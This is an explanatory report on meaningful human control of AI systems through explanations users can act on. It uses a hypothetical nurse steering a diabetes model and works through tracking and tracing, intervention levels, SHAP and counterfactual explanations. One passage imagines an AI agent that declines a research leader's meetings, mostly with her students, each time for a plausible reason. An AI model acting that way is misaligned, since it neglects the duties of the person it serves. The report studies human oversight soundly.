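# Meaningful human control of AI systems through explanations that users can act on

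## What it means to steer an AI system through its explanations

Some AI systems show users why they produced an output, and a few let users act on that explanation to change later outputs, which researchers call explanatory model steering. The users are mostly specialists in fields other than machine learning, such as nurses, loan officers or laboratory doctors. The hope is that a person who understands a system can also control it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that people can exercise effective control when developers build in explainability from the design stage, but this is an assumption that researchers can test.

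Suppose a nurse uses a model to estimate her patients' risk of diabetes. The model calculates a score from each patient's age, blood pressure, body mass index and blood glucose, and the name of the clinic that sent the record. She notices that two patients with nearly identical measurements have very different scores. The explanation on her screen lists the clinic as the top factor. She reasons that going to a different clinic doesn't raise a patient's risk of diabetes, so she wants the model to stop using the clinic's name.

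Her model is a black-box system, meaning she can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them. She is an end user, someone who uses the system for her own work and is not a machine-learning specialist. The list of factors is an attribution explanation, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, or to outputs in general. The software might also offer her a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. Here that could be the same record from another clinic, to which the model would have given a low score.

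The nurse is hypothetical, but real medical models have had the same fault as hers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from the third.

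Models can learn similar shortcuts from patient records. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Those models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet they came close to the published results of models with the full record. The paper also describes an early version of a sepsis warning tool that scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47 when evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. An updated version held up much better under a similar check, so the fault varies from model to model.

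The nurse may still be wrong. Suppose the clinic is a specialist clinic where family doctors send people they suspect have diabetes. The clinic field then reflects another clinician's judgment, which may well improve the prediction. Yang and colleagues accept that a model can legitimately use such information when it is available, but they worry about using the model before anyone has suspected diabetes, when the information does not yet exist. The nurse therefore has a good case for removing the clinic field if she screens people whom nobody suspects of having diabetes, but a weaker one if she ranks referred patients by urgency.

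### Override, intervention, steering and recourse

People do many things with explanations besides changing models. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and listed 60 actions that the participants took or wanted to take. Some were phone calls to a pharmacist or conversations with a colleague, and others were only changes of mind, such as trusting the system more. Four of the nurse's possible responses differ in what they change and for how long.

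She can override the output by disregarding the score for the patient in front of her and recording her own assessment. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes 50 mg of penicillin where the system recommended 30 mg. The doctor's decision differs from the output, but the output stays the same. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) points out that interfaces that only let users confirm or override predictions don't change the system's future behaviour. The override protects her current patient, but the next one from the same clinic gets the same inflated score.

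She can also intervene temporarily. If the clinic is running a screening campaign and sending unusual records, she might raise, for two weeks, the score at which the software flags its patients as high-risk. The model doesn't change, and the threshold then returns to its old value.

Or she can change the model so that it treats future records differently until someone changes it again. This is steering in the full sense. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype of this kind for diabetes prediction. A healthcare expert who thinks diastolic blood pressure is unimportant can deselect it, and the system retrains the model without it. The nurse could use such a tool to deselect the clinic.

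The nurse's last option is to advise the patient on recourse, a change that an affected person makes to their own circumstances to get a different decision from an unchanged model. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) recommends counterfactual explanations for this purpose because they show people which inputs would have to differ for a better result. The nurse might learn that the model would no longer put the patient in the high-risk group at a body mass index of 27 instead of 31. The patient can use that advice, though a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better health. A counterfactual that changes only the clinic is useless as advice, but it shows the nurse that the model has a fault. Recourse and steering can therefore start from the same kind of explanation, but recourse adapts the person to the model, while steering adapts the model to a person's judgment.

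### Temporary intervention and lasting reconfiguration

The distinction between a temporary change, such as the two-week threshold, and a permanent one, such as the retrained model, comes from research on automation. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, defined an intervention as an action a user takes while using an automated system to divert it from its predefined behaviour. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats it as essential that an intervention ends after a certain period or event, when the system resumes its normal operation. A reconfiguration permanently changes the system.

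Two of his examples show why the difference matters. Some truck drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant where cars join a motorway, because it brakes when they don't want it to, and then forget to switch it back on. With an intervention button, the assistant would come back on automatically. Similarly, an office coffee machine might have a knob for extra water. If the knob affects only one cup, the next person still gets the usual coffee, but if it changes the setting permanently, everyone gets coffee made to one colleague's taste. The nurse's colleagues presumably use the same model as she does, so her changes can affect them too. Overriding a score affects one patient, while steering the model changes it for every nurse on the ward by the next morning.

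Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, especially planning. The table lists his levels for systems that decide case by case, such as the diabetes model. The examples come from his discussion of warehouses and industrial maintenance.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects an output and lets the system resume later | Holds back one order of goods until a storm has passed |
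| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | Adjusts the quantity in one automatic order |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Raises the pressure variation that counts as tolerable in a pump |
| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect | Checks whether earlier, correct warnings would have survived the higher threshold |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | Delays certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
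| 6 | Influences several interdependent cases, aware of side effects | Puts an order on hold although other deliveries depend on it |

Interventions at all six levels are temporary. The nurse's override belongs at Level 2, so Herrmann uses "intervention" more broadly than this report, which has a separate word for replacing a single output. The nurse's two-week threshold belongs at Level 5. It comes closest to steering because it affects future patients, but it falls short because it expires. Herrmann derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions. He did not test it on users, and he knows of no complete intervention interface that could be used to test it.

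Herrmann's rule is that when users keep making the same intervention, somebody should consider a reconfiguration. If the nurse overrides scores from one clinic every day, her overrides are a sign that the model needs changing. The system might then propose the change, she might make a small adjustment herself, or she might ask technical staff to do it. In each case, Herrmann wants people to make the final decision.

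Software can blur the distinction between a one-time override and a lasting change to the system. Esposito and colleagues designed an interface for Rhino-Cyt, a system that classifies cells in samples from the nose. A doctor can choose a different cell type or edit the text that justifies the classification, and the design uses this feedback to retrain the model. A doctor who only wanted to fix one cell may therefore alter how the system classifies later ones. This makes Schmidt and Herrmann's request that users be able to tell a short-term change from a configuration especially relevant here. Esposito and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether the edits would improve Rhino-Cyt.

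### From an explanation to a changed model

The nurse could try to correct the model without any explanation by marking wrong scores and supplying the right answers, but these corrections don't include the reason a score was wrong. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that sorts email. A user can label a colleague's message about baseball as personal, but the label gives the user no direct control over which words the program will use next time. If the program shows how much each word counted, the user can raise or lower a word's weight. Similarly, an explanation lets the nurse identify the clinic as the cause of the wrong scores, which the training procedure would otherwise have to work out from the corrected scores.

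An explanation may also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. A model that relies on which clinic a record came from will do well on test records from the clinics it was trained on, as the pneumonia network did on images from its two training hospitals.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language-processing systems, describes the procedure as three steps: the system shows an explanation, a person gives feedback on it, and the feedback is used to update the model. In one early experiment it reviews, crowd workers picked out words that should not have counted towards a text classifier's predictions. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier, and its performance on new material improved in each of three rounds. The procedure can therefore work, but only if the explanation is true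 of the model, the user draws the right correction from it, and the correction changes the model as the user meant.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the variables that actually affected the output. Many explanations of black-box systems come from a separate method that approximates the model, and the approximation can be wrong. If the clinic tops the list only because the method divides credit badly among related features, the nurse will remove something harmless and leave the real problem in place. Even a faithful list has limits. Yang and colleagues warn that feature importance cannot establish how much clinicians' earlier judgments contributed to a prediction, which is close to what the nurse wants to know.

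Users can struggle to find faults through explanations and to choose a remedy. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) planted faults in a data set on house prices and asked 21 people to check the system with two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. Most were computer science students, and the rest were developers, data scientists or researchers. They reported good understanding and high confidence, but only two found a planted fault with SHAP and one with LIME. The online survey was small, neither tool was made for finding faults, and the participants were not experts on housing. A nurse, by contrast, would know at once that a clinic's name is an unlikely cause of diabetes, but her expertise would help less with a subtler fault, such as too much weight on a blood test that is somewhat relevant. She would also have to choose whether to delete the clinic field, limit its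 weight or ask for more records from other clinics, and a list of scores does not show which is best.

Even a correct diagnosis and a sensible remedy may not have the intended effect on the model. Non-experts cannot manipulate deep neural networks directly, as *Actionable AI* (2025) notes, so a developer has to build a way for the nurse's click to change the model's parameters. Deleting the clinic field and retraining is about the simplest way to do this, but it can still fail. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray alone were right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from one institution. Ordinary records also contain clues to their origin. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, laboratory results depend on a site's instruments, reagents and test-ordering habits. A retrained diabetes model could therefore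 recover much of the information in the clinic field. The nurse would have little chance of noticing, and could reasonably believe that she had succeeded, because the clinic would no longer appear in the list of factors.

Because of that possibility, we need to ask both whether users can steer AI systems through explanations and how anyone would know that they had, since neither the user's confidence nor the new explanation is enough to show it. Even if the nurse succeeds and the scores no longer depend on the clinic in any form, she may have made the model worse for patients whose referral carried real information, or changed it for colleagues who never agreed. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control also require that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and lead back to a person who understands it technically and morally (tracing). The last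 question is therefore when successful steering amounts to control.

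## Deciding what human control has to achieve

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. It still has no definition that everyone accepts.

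Critics of autonomous weapons doubted that a robot could tell a civilian from a combatant, and some held that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however capable it became. They also foresaw a responsibility gap, in which nobody could fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody controlled the machine that caused it. Article 36 responded that humans must stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

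An army could claim to meet that demand by giving an operator a button that approves or stops each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why the button is not enough. The operator may lack the information to do anything but press it by reflex when a light goes on. She may be able to stop a launch but have no influence on earlier choices that matter more, or she may misjudge what the weapon can do. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators have little time and tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes. Blaming the operator afterwards would be unfair and might fail in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The nurse would be in much the same position if her screen showed only a risk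 score and an "accept" button, because she would have authority over every score but could not know that the clinic's name was behind some of them.

Some critics concluded that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing procedures are enough, since a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, the robustness of its software and the training of its operators, among other things. But they agree that the person in control may be far from the effect in time and space. This matters for steering, because a nurse who removes the clinic on Monday is not there to approve each score the model produces on Thursday.

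### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account on a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. On this view, people can still be responsible for a decision when they hand part of it to a machine.

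According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person needs guidance control to be responsible for an action. The process that led to her action must respond to reasons, so that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have changed what she did. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger on the street and knows he should help, but cannot leave the house, lacks this kind of control. The process must also be her own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's reasons. However, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, so he cannot blame it for the result.

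Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines and several people. In the nurse's case, the process would include the model, the screen, her judgment, the developers who maintain the model, and the hospital's rules for using it.

Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, which requires this whole system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the room gets warmer and stays put when only the humidity changes.

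Good results are not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies without a mistake, but does so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. If someone showed it a husky in the snow, it would answer "wolf". For the nurse's screening model, tracking requires at least that two statements be true:

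- If a patient's blood glucose were higher and nothing else changed, the score would be higher.
- If the same patient had come from another clinic, the score would be the same.

Her model probably passes the blood glucose test, but it fails the clinic test.

Tracking also covers changes in people's reasons. If the hospital switched from screening to ranking referred patients, the clinic would become relevant, and the model should respond to it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians about clinical decision support, similarly takes tracking to mean that a system can adjust to moral or factual input.

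The purpose determines how reliable the response has to be. People can also improve tracking by changing where they use a machine. A self-driving car that cannot safely handle cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Similarly, the hospital could leave the clinic in the model but stop using the model for screening.

The tracing condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. At least one person who designs, operates or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

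Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check in advance whether the plane's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could not have found out, the responsibility may lie with the engineers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. Developers can meet that duty, for example, by showing the nurse how much the clinic counts.

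A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the nurse's model now responds to the right facts for every kind of patient the ward admits. The developers know where it stops being reliable but consider its use the nurses' business. The nurses accept responsibility for their patients but have never learned the model's limits. The system meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the model's limits and feels responsible for its use. If the ward began to admit patients for whom the model is unreliable, nobody would notice in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who answer for its use but overestimate what it can do.

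Now suppose that the model still uses the clinic's name. The chief developer knows this, has told the hospital and accepts that patients may blame her for missed cases. The system meets the tracing condition but fails tracking, because the scores depend on something that nobody wants them to depend on. Steering could repair this fault directly, but it would help with the gap between developers and nurses only if the nurses learned from the explanations what the model cannot do.

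### Four properties for designers

Developers can't work out what to build from tracking and tracing alone, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four more concrete properties, using self-driving cars and software that scores video job interviews as examples. In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system with all four could still fall short. They developed the list through discussions among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, but did not test it on a working system.

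Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to define a moral operational design domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate, and a moral domain adds what the system ought and ought not to do there. A steering interface would need such limits on edits. The nurse might be allowed to remove the clinic for screening but not to lower the scores of patients who miss appointments. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to stay blurred because people disagree about morals, so they want humans to decide when to depart from the boundaries.

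People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring example, the employer, the applicants and the software may each use a different definition of competence. Similarly, when the nurse deselects "clinic", she means that a patient's origin should not influence the score, but the software may delete only one column. The interface should make clear which of these will happen.

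People also need enough authority to meet their responsibilities, and enough ability to use that authority. A manager who may reject any hiring recommendation but merely signs them off has authority he is not really able to use. A nurse who can delete a field but cannot see how this affects other patients' scores is not much better off. If the hospital wants to hold her responsible for the retrained model, it must give her a way to check and undo her edit.

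Finally, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for links between what the system does and what people decided. A person who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and others should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. They admit that this requirement may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. For steering, it suggests warning the nurse before she confirms an edit that will affect her colleagues' patients, and logging who changed what and why.

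### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but don't specify whose. They do suggest that a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions rather than an individual driver's interpretation of the rules.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ranking reasons by how close they are to the action. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells their example of Lucy, who wants to drive her automated car herself. The car gives her control but takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive is a proximal reason, meaning one close to the action. Safety is a more distal reason, and in their scheme a proximal reason never overrides a more distal one. The nurse's wish to delete a field would be proximal, and the hospital's aim of finding diabetes early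 would be distal.

A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still neglect distal ones. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, whose supervision is part of her job. Similarly, each of the nurse's edits might remove a factor that seemed irrelevant for one patient, but together they might leave a model that misses diabetes in a whole group of patients.

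Baum and colleagues propose that the research leader set out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect the agent's record and revise these instructions. This is a philosophical proposal about agents and has not been tested in a trial. It still fits steering quite well, because a steering edit also sets conditions for future cases.

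Another possibility is to track the standards of a profession. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts the tracking condition to research by asking whether a method follows criteria that a scientific community accepts. The equivalent for a hospital would be clinical guidelines, which would protect patients from one nurse's idiosyncrasies but may offer little guidance on a particular field in a particular model.

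Kozlovski raises a more basic objection, that the relevant reasons may not settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Giving each reason a numerical weight would produce an answer, but only by assuming a common unit of measurement that may not exist. The nurse's threshold could raise the same difficulty, because a lower one finds more cases early but also sends more healthy people for tests. Kozlovski mentions flagging such cases for a human and leaves the solution to future research. I would not count this against steering in particular, since a steering interface at least lets people make the choice openly. The hospital still has to decide who may make it.

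### Good reasons or the reasons people have

Tracking, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the weapon system is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly to blame.

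The philosopher Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the ones people act on. Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One answer is to define the car's moral domain so that the car doesn't evaluate passengers' destinations.

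This example supports steering less well. If the nurse lowered everyone's score to shorten her list of phone calls, the harm would fall on her patients, who have no say in the edit. Because the child's money is involved, even the gambler's case is less clear than Kozlovski suggests. Where errors can harm other people, there is little benefit in a model that follows its user's bad reasons.

Veluwenkamp also saw a problem with tracking only good reasons. If preventing illness is a reason for everyone, a system that responds to it doesn't respond to any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. The research leader has a duty to supervise her students because she is their supervisor, whether or not she wants to. Baum and colleagues accept that this works only where somebody has such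 a role, which is normally true in a hospital. It also gives a sensible answer for the nurse, whose model should track the reasons she has as these patients' nurse, which may differ from what she wants at the moment.

### When no single person understands the system

Taken literally, the tracing condition rules out a system that nobody understands as a whole, even if many people understand its parts. How strict this is depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski points out that it could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. The original definition refers to capabilities and effects, so a well-trained person could satisfy it for a black-box system.

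The person making a decision may still not know that the software advising them is biased. Kozlovski discusses the case of Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. It is hard to hold him responsible for the discrimination because he doesn't know about it, can't explain why it happened and doesn't share the values behind it. A faithful explanation of the software's advice might have alerted him to the bias.

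Explanations have limits here too. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. This gives a reason for the banana but doesn't show why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. If a model uses thousands of variables, each with a tiny effect, a short list of reasons may mislead. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

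Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, which increases as a system better satisfies tracking and tracing. Psychiatrists can follow how a model uses the features of a brain scan better when they choose those features themselves, such as cortical thickness, than when a neural network constructs them. Even when the network constructs them, Ratti argues, scientists keep control over other parts of the work. Treating control as a matter of degree makes partial understanding worth having and suits a test that compares one interface with another. But it shouldn't excuse a hospital where everyone understands only part of the system and nobody answers for the result. The logs that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend would show afterwards who decided what, but they would not give anyone the understanding needed to prevent harm. The hospital would still have to find or train someone to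 be responsible, and that person may well not be the nurse.

### Why following every edit is not enough

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons more than whether they causally operate it. If the nurse's interface carried out every edit exactly as she entered it, she would have a great deal of causal control, but the system could still fail the tracking condition.

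The nurse's edit may not fully serve her reason for making it, for example if the laboratory results still reveal the clinic she deleted. Or the edit may serve her reason, but that reason may conflict with her duties as a nurse, for example if her referred patients needed the information in the clinic field. In both cases the software has followed her instruction.

To find out whether steering has given the nurse meaningful control, someone therefore has to compare how the model treats patients after her edit, including patients she wasn't thinking of, with what her role requires. A hospital might hold back each edit until a colleague has checked its effect on past records. Fewer of the nurse's edits would take effect, but the system might track the relevant reasons better.

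## What attribution and counterfactual explanations tell a user

The nurse has to decide what to edit using only what she sees on her screen. An attribution explanation and a counterfactual explanation of the same output can lead her to different corrections, even when both are accurate. A model small enough to work through by hand shows why.

Suppose her diabetes model has three inputs: blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, body mass index (BMI), and a clinic field, which is 1 for records from one particular clinic and 0 for all others. It calculates

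$$z = -9 + 0.05 \times \text{glucose} + 0.08 \times \text{BMI} + 1.2 \times \text{clinic}$$

and flags the patient as high-risk when z is above 0. The number z is the logarithm of the odds of diabetes, so a z of 0 means a risk of 50%. The weights are fictitious and have no medical meaning.

A patient from the clinic with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 30 has z = −9 + 6 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 0.6, a risk of about 65%, so the model flags her. We can see this model's formula, so we can compare each explanation with what the model does. A real black-box system would have many more inputs and no formula for the nurse to read.

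### How Shapley attribution divides an output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which Weber later tested alongside LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output.

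Imagine that someone knows nothing about the patient and therefore expects the average output. She then learns the patient's features one at a time and notes how far each one moves her expectation. The size of each step can depend on what she already knows, so the Shapley value averages the steps over every possible order. For feature i it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

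Here F is the set of all features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores and the average output must add up to the patient's output. A feature missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before with every combination of the other features, its score must not fall.

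In a linear model whose features are unrelated, the order makes no difference, and each score is the feature's weight times the patient's value minus the average, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the average patient has a glucose of 110 and a BMI of 28, and a quarter of all patients come from the clinic, so the clinic field averages 0.25.

| Input | Patient | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
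|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 120 | 110 | 0.05 × 10 | 0.50 |
| BMI | 30 | 28 | 0.08 × 2 | 0.16 |
| Clinic | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 × 0.75 | 0.90 |

The average output is −0.96, and the three attributions add 1.56 to reach 0.6. The clinic accounts for more than half of the difference, so the nurse has good reason to be suspicious of it.

She could easily misread the glucose score. It is about a third of the total, but the model would still flag this patient if her glucose were ordinary, because returning it to 110 lowers z by only 0.50, to 0.1. The attributions explain how far z is from the average output, while the flag depends on how far z is from 0, so a large score doesn't mean that changing the feature would change whether the model flags the patient.

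The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the hospital took its averages only from the clinic's own patients, the average of the clinic field would be 1 and its attribution would be 1.2 × 0 = 0. The model would be the same, and moving the patient to another clinic would still remove her flag, but the nurse would see nothing wrong.

Shapley values also depend on how the method treats related features. Suppose glucose averages 125 among the clinic's patients and 105 among everyone else, and half of all patients with a glucose of 120 come from the clinic. Learning that a patient comes from the clinic then also raises her expected glucose. Learning the clinic before the glucose raises the model's expected output by 1.65, while learning it afterward raises it by only 0.60. The clinic's Shapley value is the average, about 1.13, and glucose gets about 0.28. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP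 this way, but they also describe a common simplification that treats features as independent, which gives the 0.90 and 0.50 in the table. Both versions are correct, though the nurse is unlikely to know which one her software uses. The simplified one suits her purpose better because she wants to know what the model does with the clinic field, and the other also includes the effect of the higher glucose levels common among the clinic's patients.

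Near-duplicate features can even make the order of the list arbitrary. If the records contain both the clinic's name and its postcode, two training runs could produce equally accurate models, one relying on the name and the other on the postcode. A ranking that is faithful to each model would differ between them, so it wouldn't be stable. Ranking the two features as tied would make the list stable but incomplete, because it would no longer order every pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. It proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models and accepting ties between features that carry the same information. The nurse could therefore see the clinic drop down the list after any retraining, even if nobody had tried to remove it.

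### How a counterfactual search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could act on without knowing how the model works. In their example, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have offered him the loan if he had earned £45,000. This counterfactual changes only his income. Ideally, a counterfactual describes the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual case.

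Their method searches for a changed record x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where x is the actual record, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two records. The first term is large when the changed record misses the desired output, and the second is large when the record has changed a lot. The number λ sets how much a miss counts. In practice, a program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target, and looks for the best record each time.

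For the nurse's patient, any record with a z below 0 is a counterfactual, and there are many. Lowering glucose alone by more than 12 points brings z below 0, as does lowering BMI alone by more than 7.5.

| Change | New z | Correction it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic from 1 to 0 | −0.60 | Remove the clinic field |
| Glucose from 120 to 107 | −0.05 | Make glucose count for less |
| BMI from 30 to 22 | −0.04 | Make BMI count for less |
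| Glucose to 114 and BMI to 26 | −0.02 | Raise the threshold for a flag |

All four rows are true of the model, but each leaves out the other three. They suggest different corrections because a counterfactual shows where the boundary lies in one direction, but not whether it should lie there. If the nurse saw only the glucose row, she might decide the model was too sensitive to glucose. Reducing the weight on glucose would remove this flag, but the clinic would still influence the result, and the model could miss people with diabetes.

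Which row she sees depends largely on how the software measures distance. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, give a common formula, which divides each change by the range of the feature and adds up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Suppose glucose varies over a range of 140 points and BMI over a range of 30. As a fraction of each range, lowering glucose by 13 is a change of 0.09 and lowering BMI by 8 is a change of 0.27, but changing the clinic is a change of 1, because a yes-or-no field can only move across its whole range. The search would return the glucose change because it is the smallest, and the nurse's explanation would not mention the clinic, although the clinic has the highest attribution.

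Software for recourse often rules out changes that a person could not or would not make. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, discarded counterfactuals in which an applicant's income or credit score went down, which makes sense for advice. But a steering tool needs to include changes that are impossible for the patient. A designer who ruled them out might lock the clinic field, since where a patient was first seen is in the past, and so remove the one counterfactual that would show the nurse the fault.

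Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several different counterfactuals in many situations, because the closest one may not be the most helpful. Even with only five inputs per loan application, Choudhury and colleagues extracted up to 15 counterfactuals from their model for each refusal.

In a pilot, the researchers asked 20 crowd workers which counterfactuals they preferred, and the workers chose the one that was closer by the formula above in about 64% of cases. The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, each person imagined being refused credit and chose between two counterfactuals in 25 cases. The researchers used these choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change each input. In the second interview, people chose between a counterfactual that was easier by these estimates and one that was closer by the formula, and they chose the easier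 one 80.2% of the time. Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. One rejected any target credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

The study measured what applicants would be willing to do, not whether they understood the model, so it applies only indirectly to steering. It does show that no single distance measure suits everyone. The nurse would presumably need a different one, since the most useful counterfactual for her changes something that should make no difference.

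Even a full set of counterfactuals for one patient can mislead the nurse about the next. Another patient from the clinic, with the same BMI and a glucose of 140, has a z of 1.6. Without the clinic, her z would be 0.4 and the model would still flag her, so she has no counterfactual that changes only the clinic. Yet the clinic adds 1.2 to z for both patients. Attribution does better here because it gives the clinic 0.90 in both cases. With single-change counterfactuals, the nurse would find the clinic's effect only in patients whose z is between 0 and 1.2.

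### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the linear model, the nurse could recover most weights from the attributions if she knew the averages. For instance, dividing the clinic's 0.90 by 0.75 gives a weight of 1.2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of recovery is unreliable for more flexible models.

Their theorems concern attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method for neural networks.

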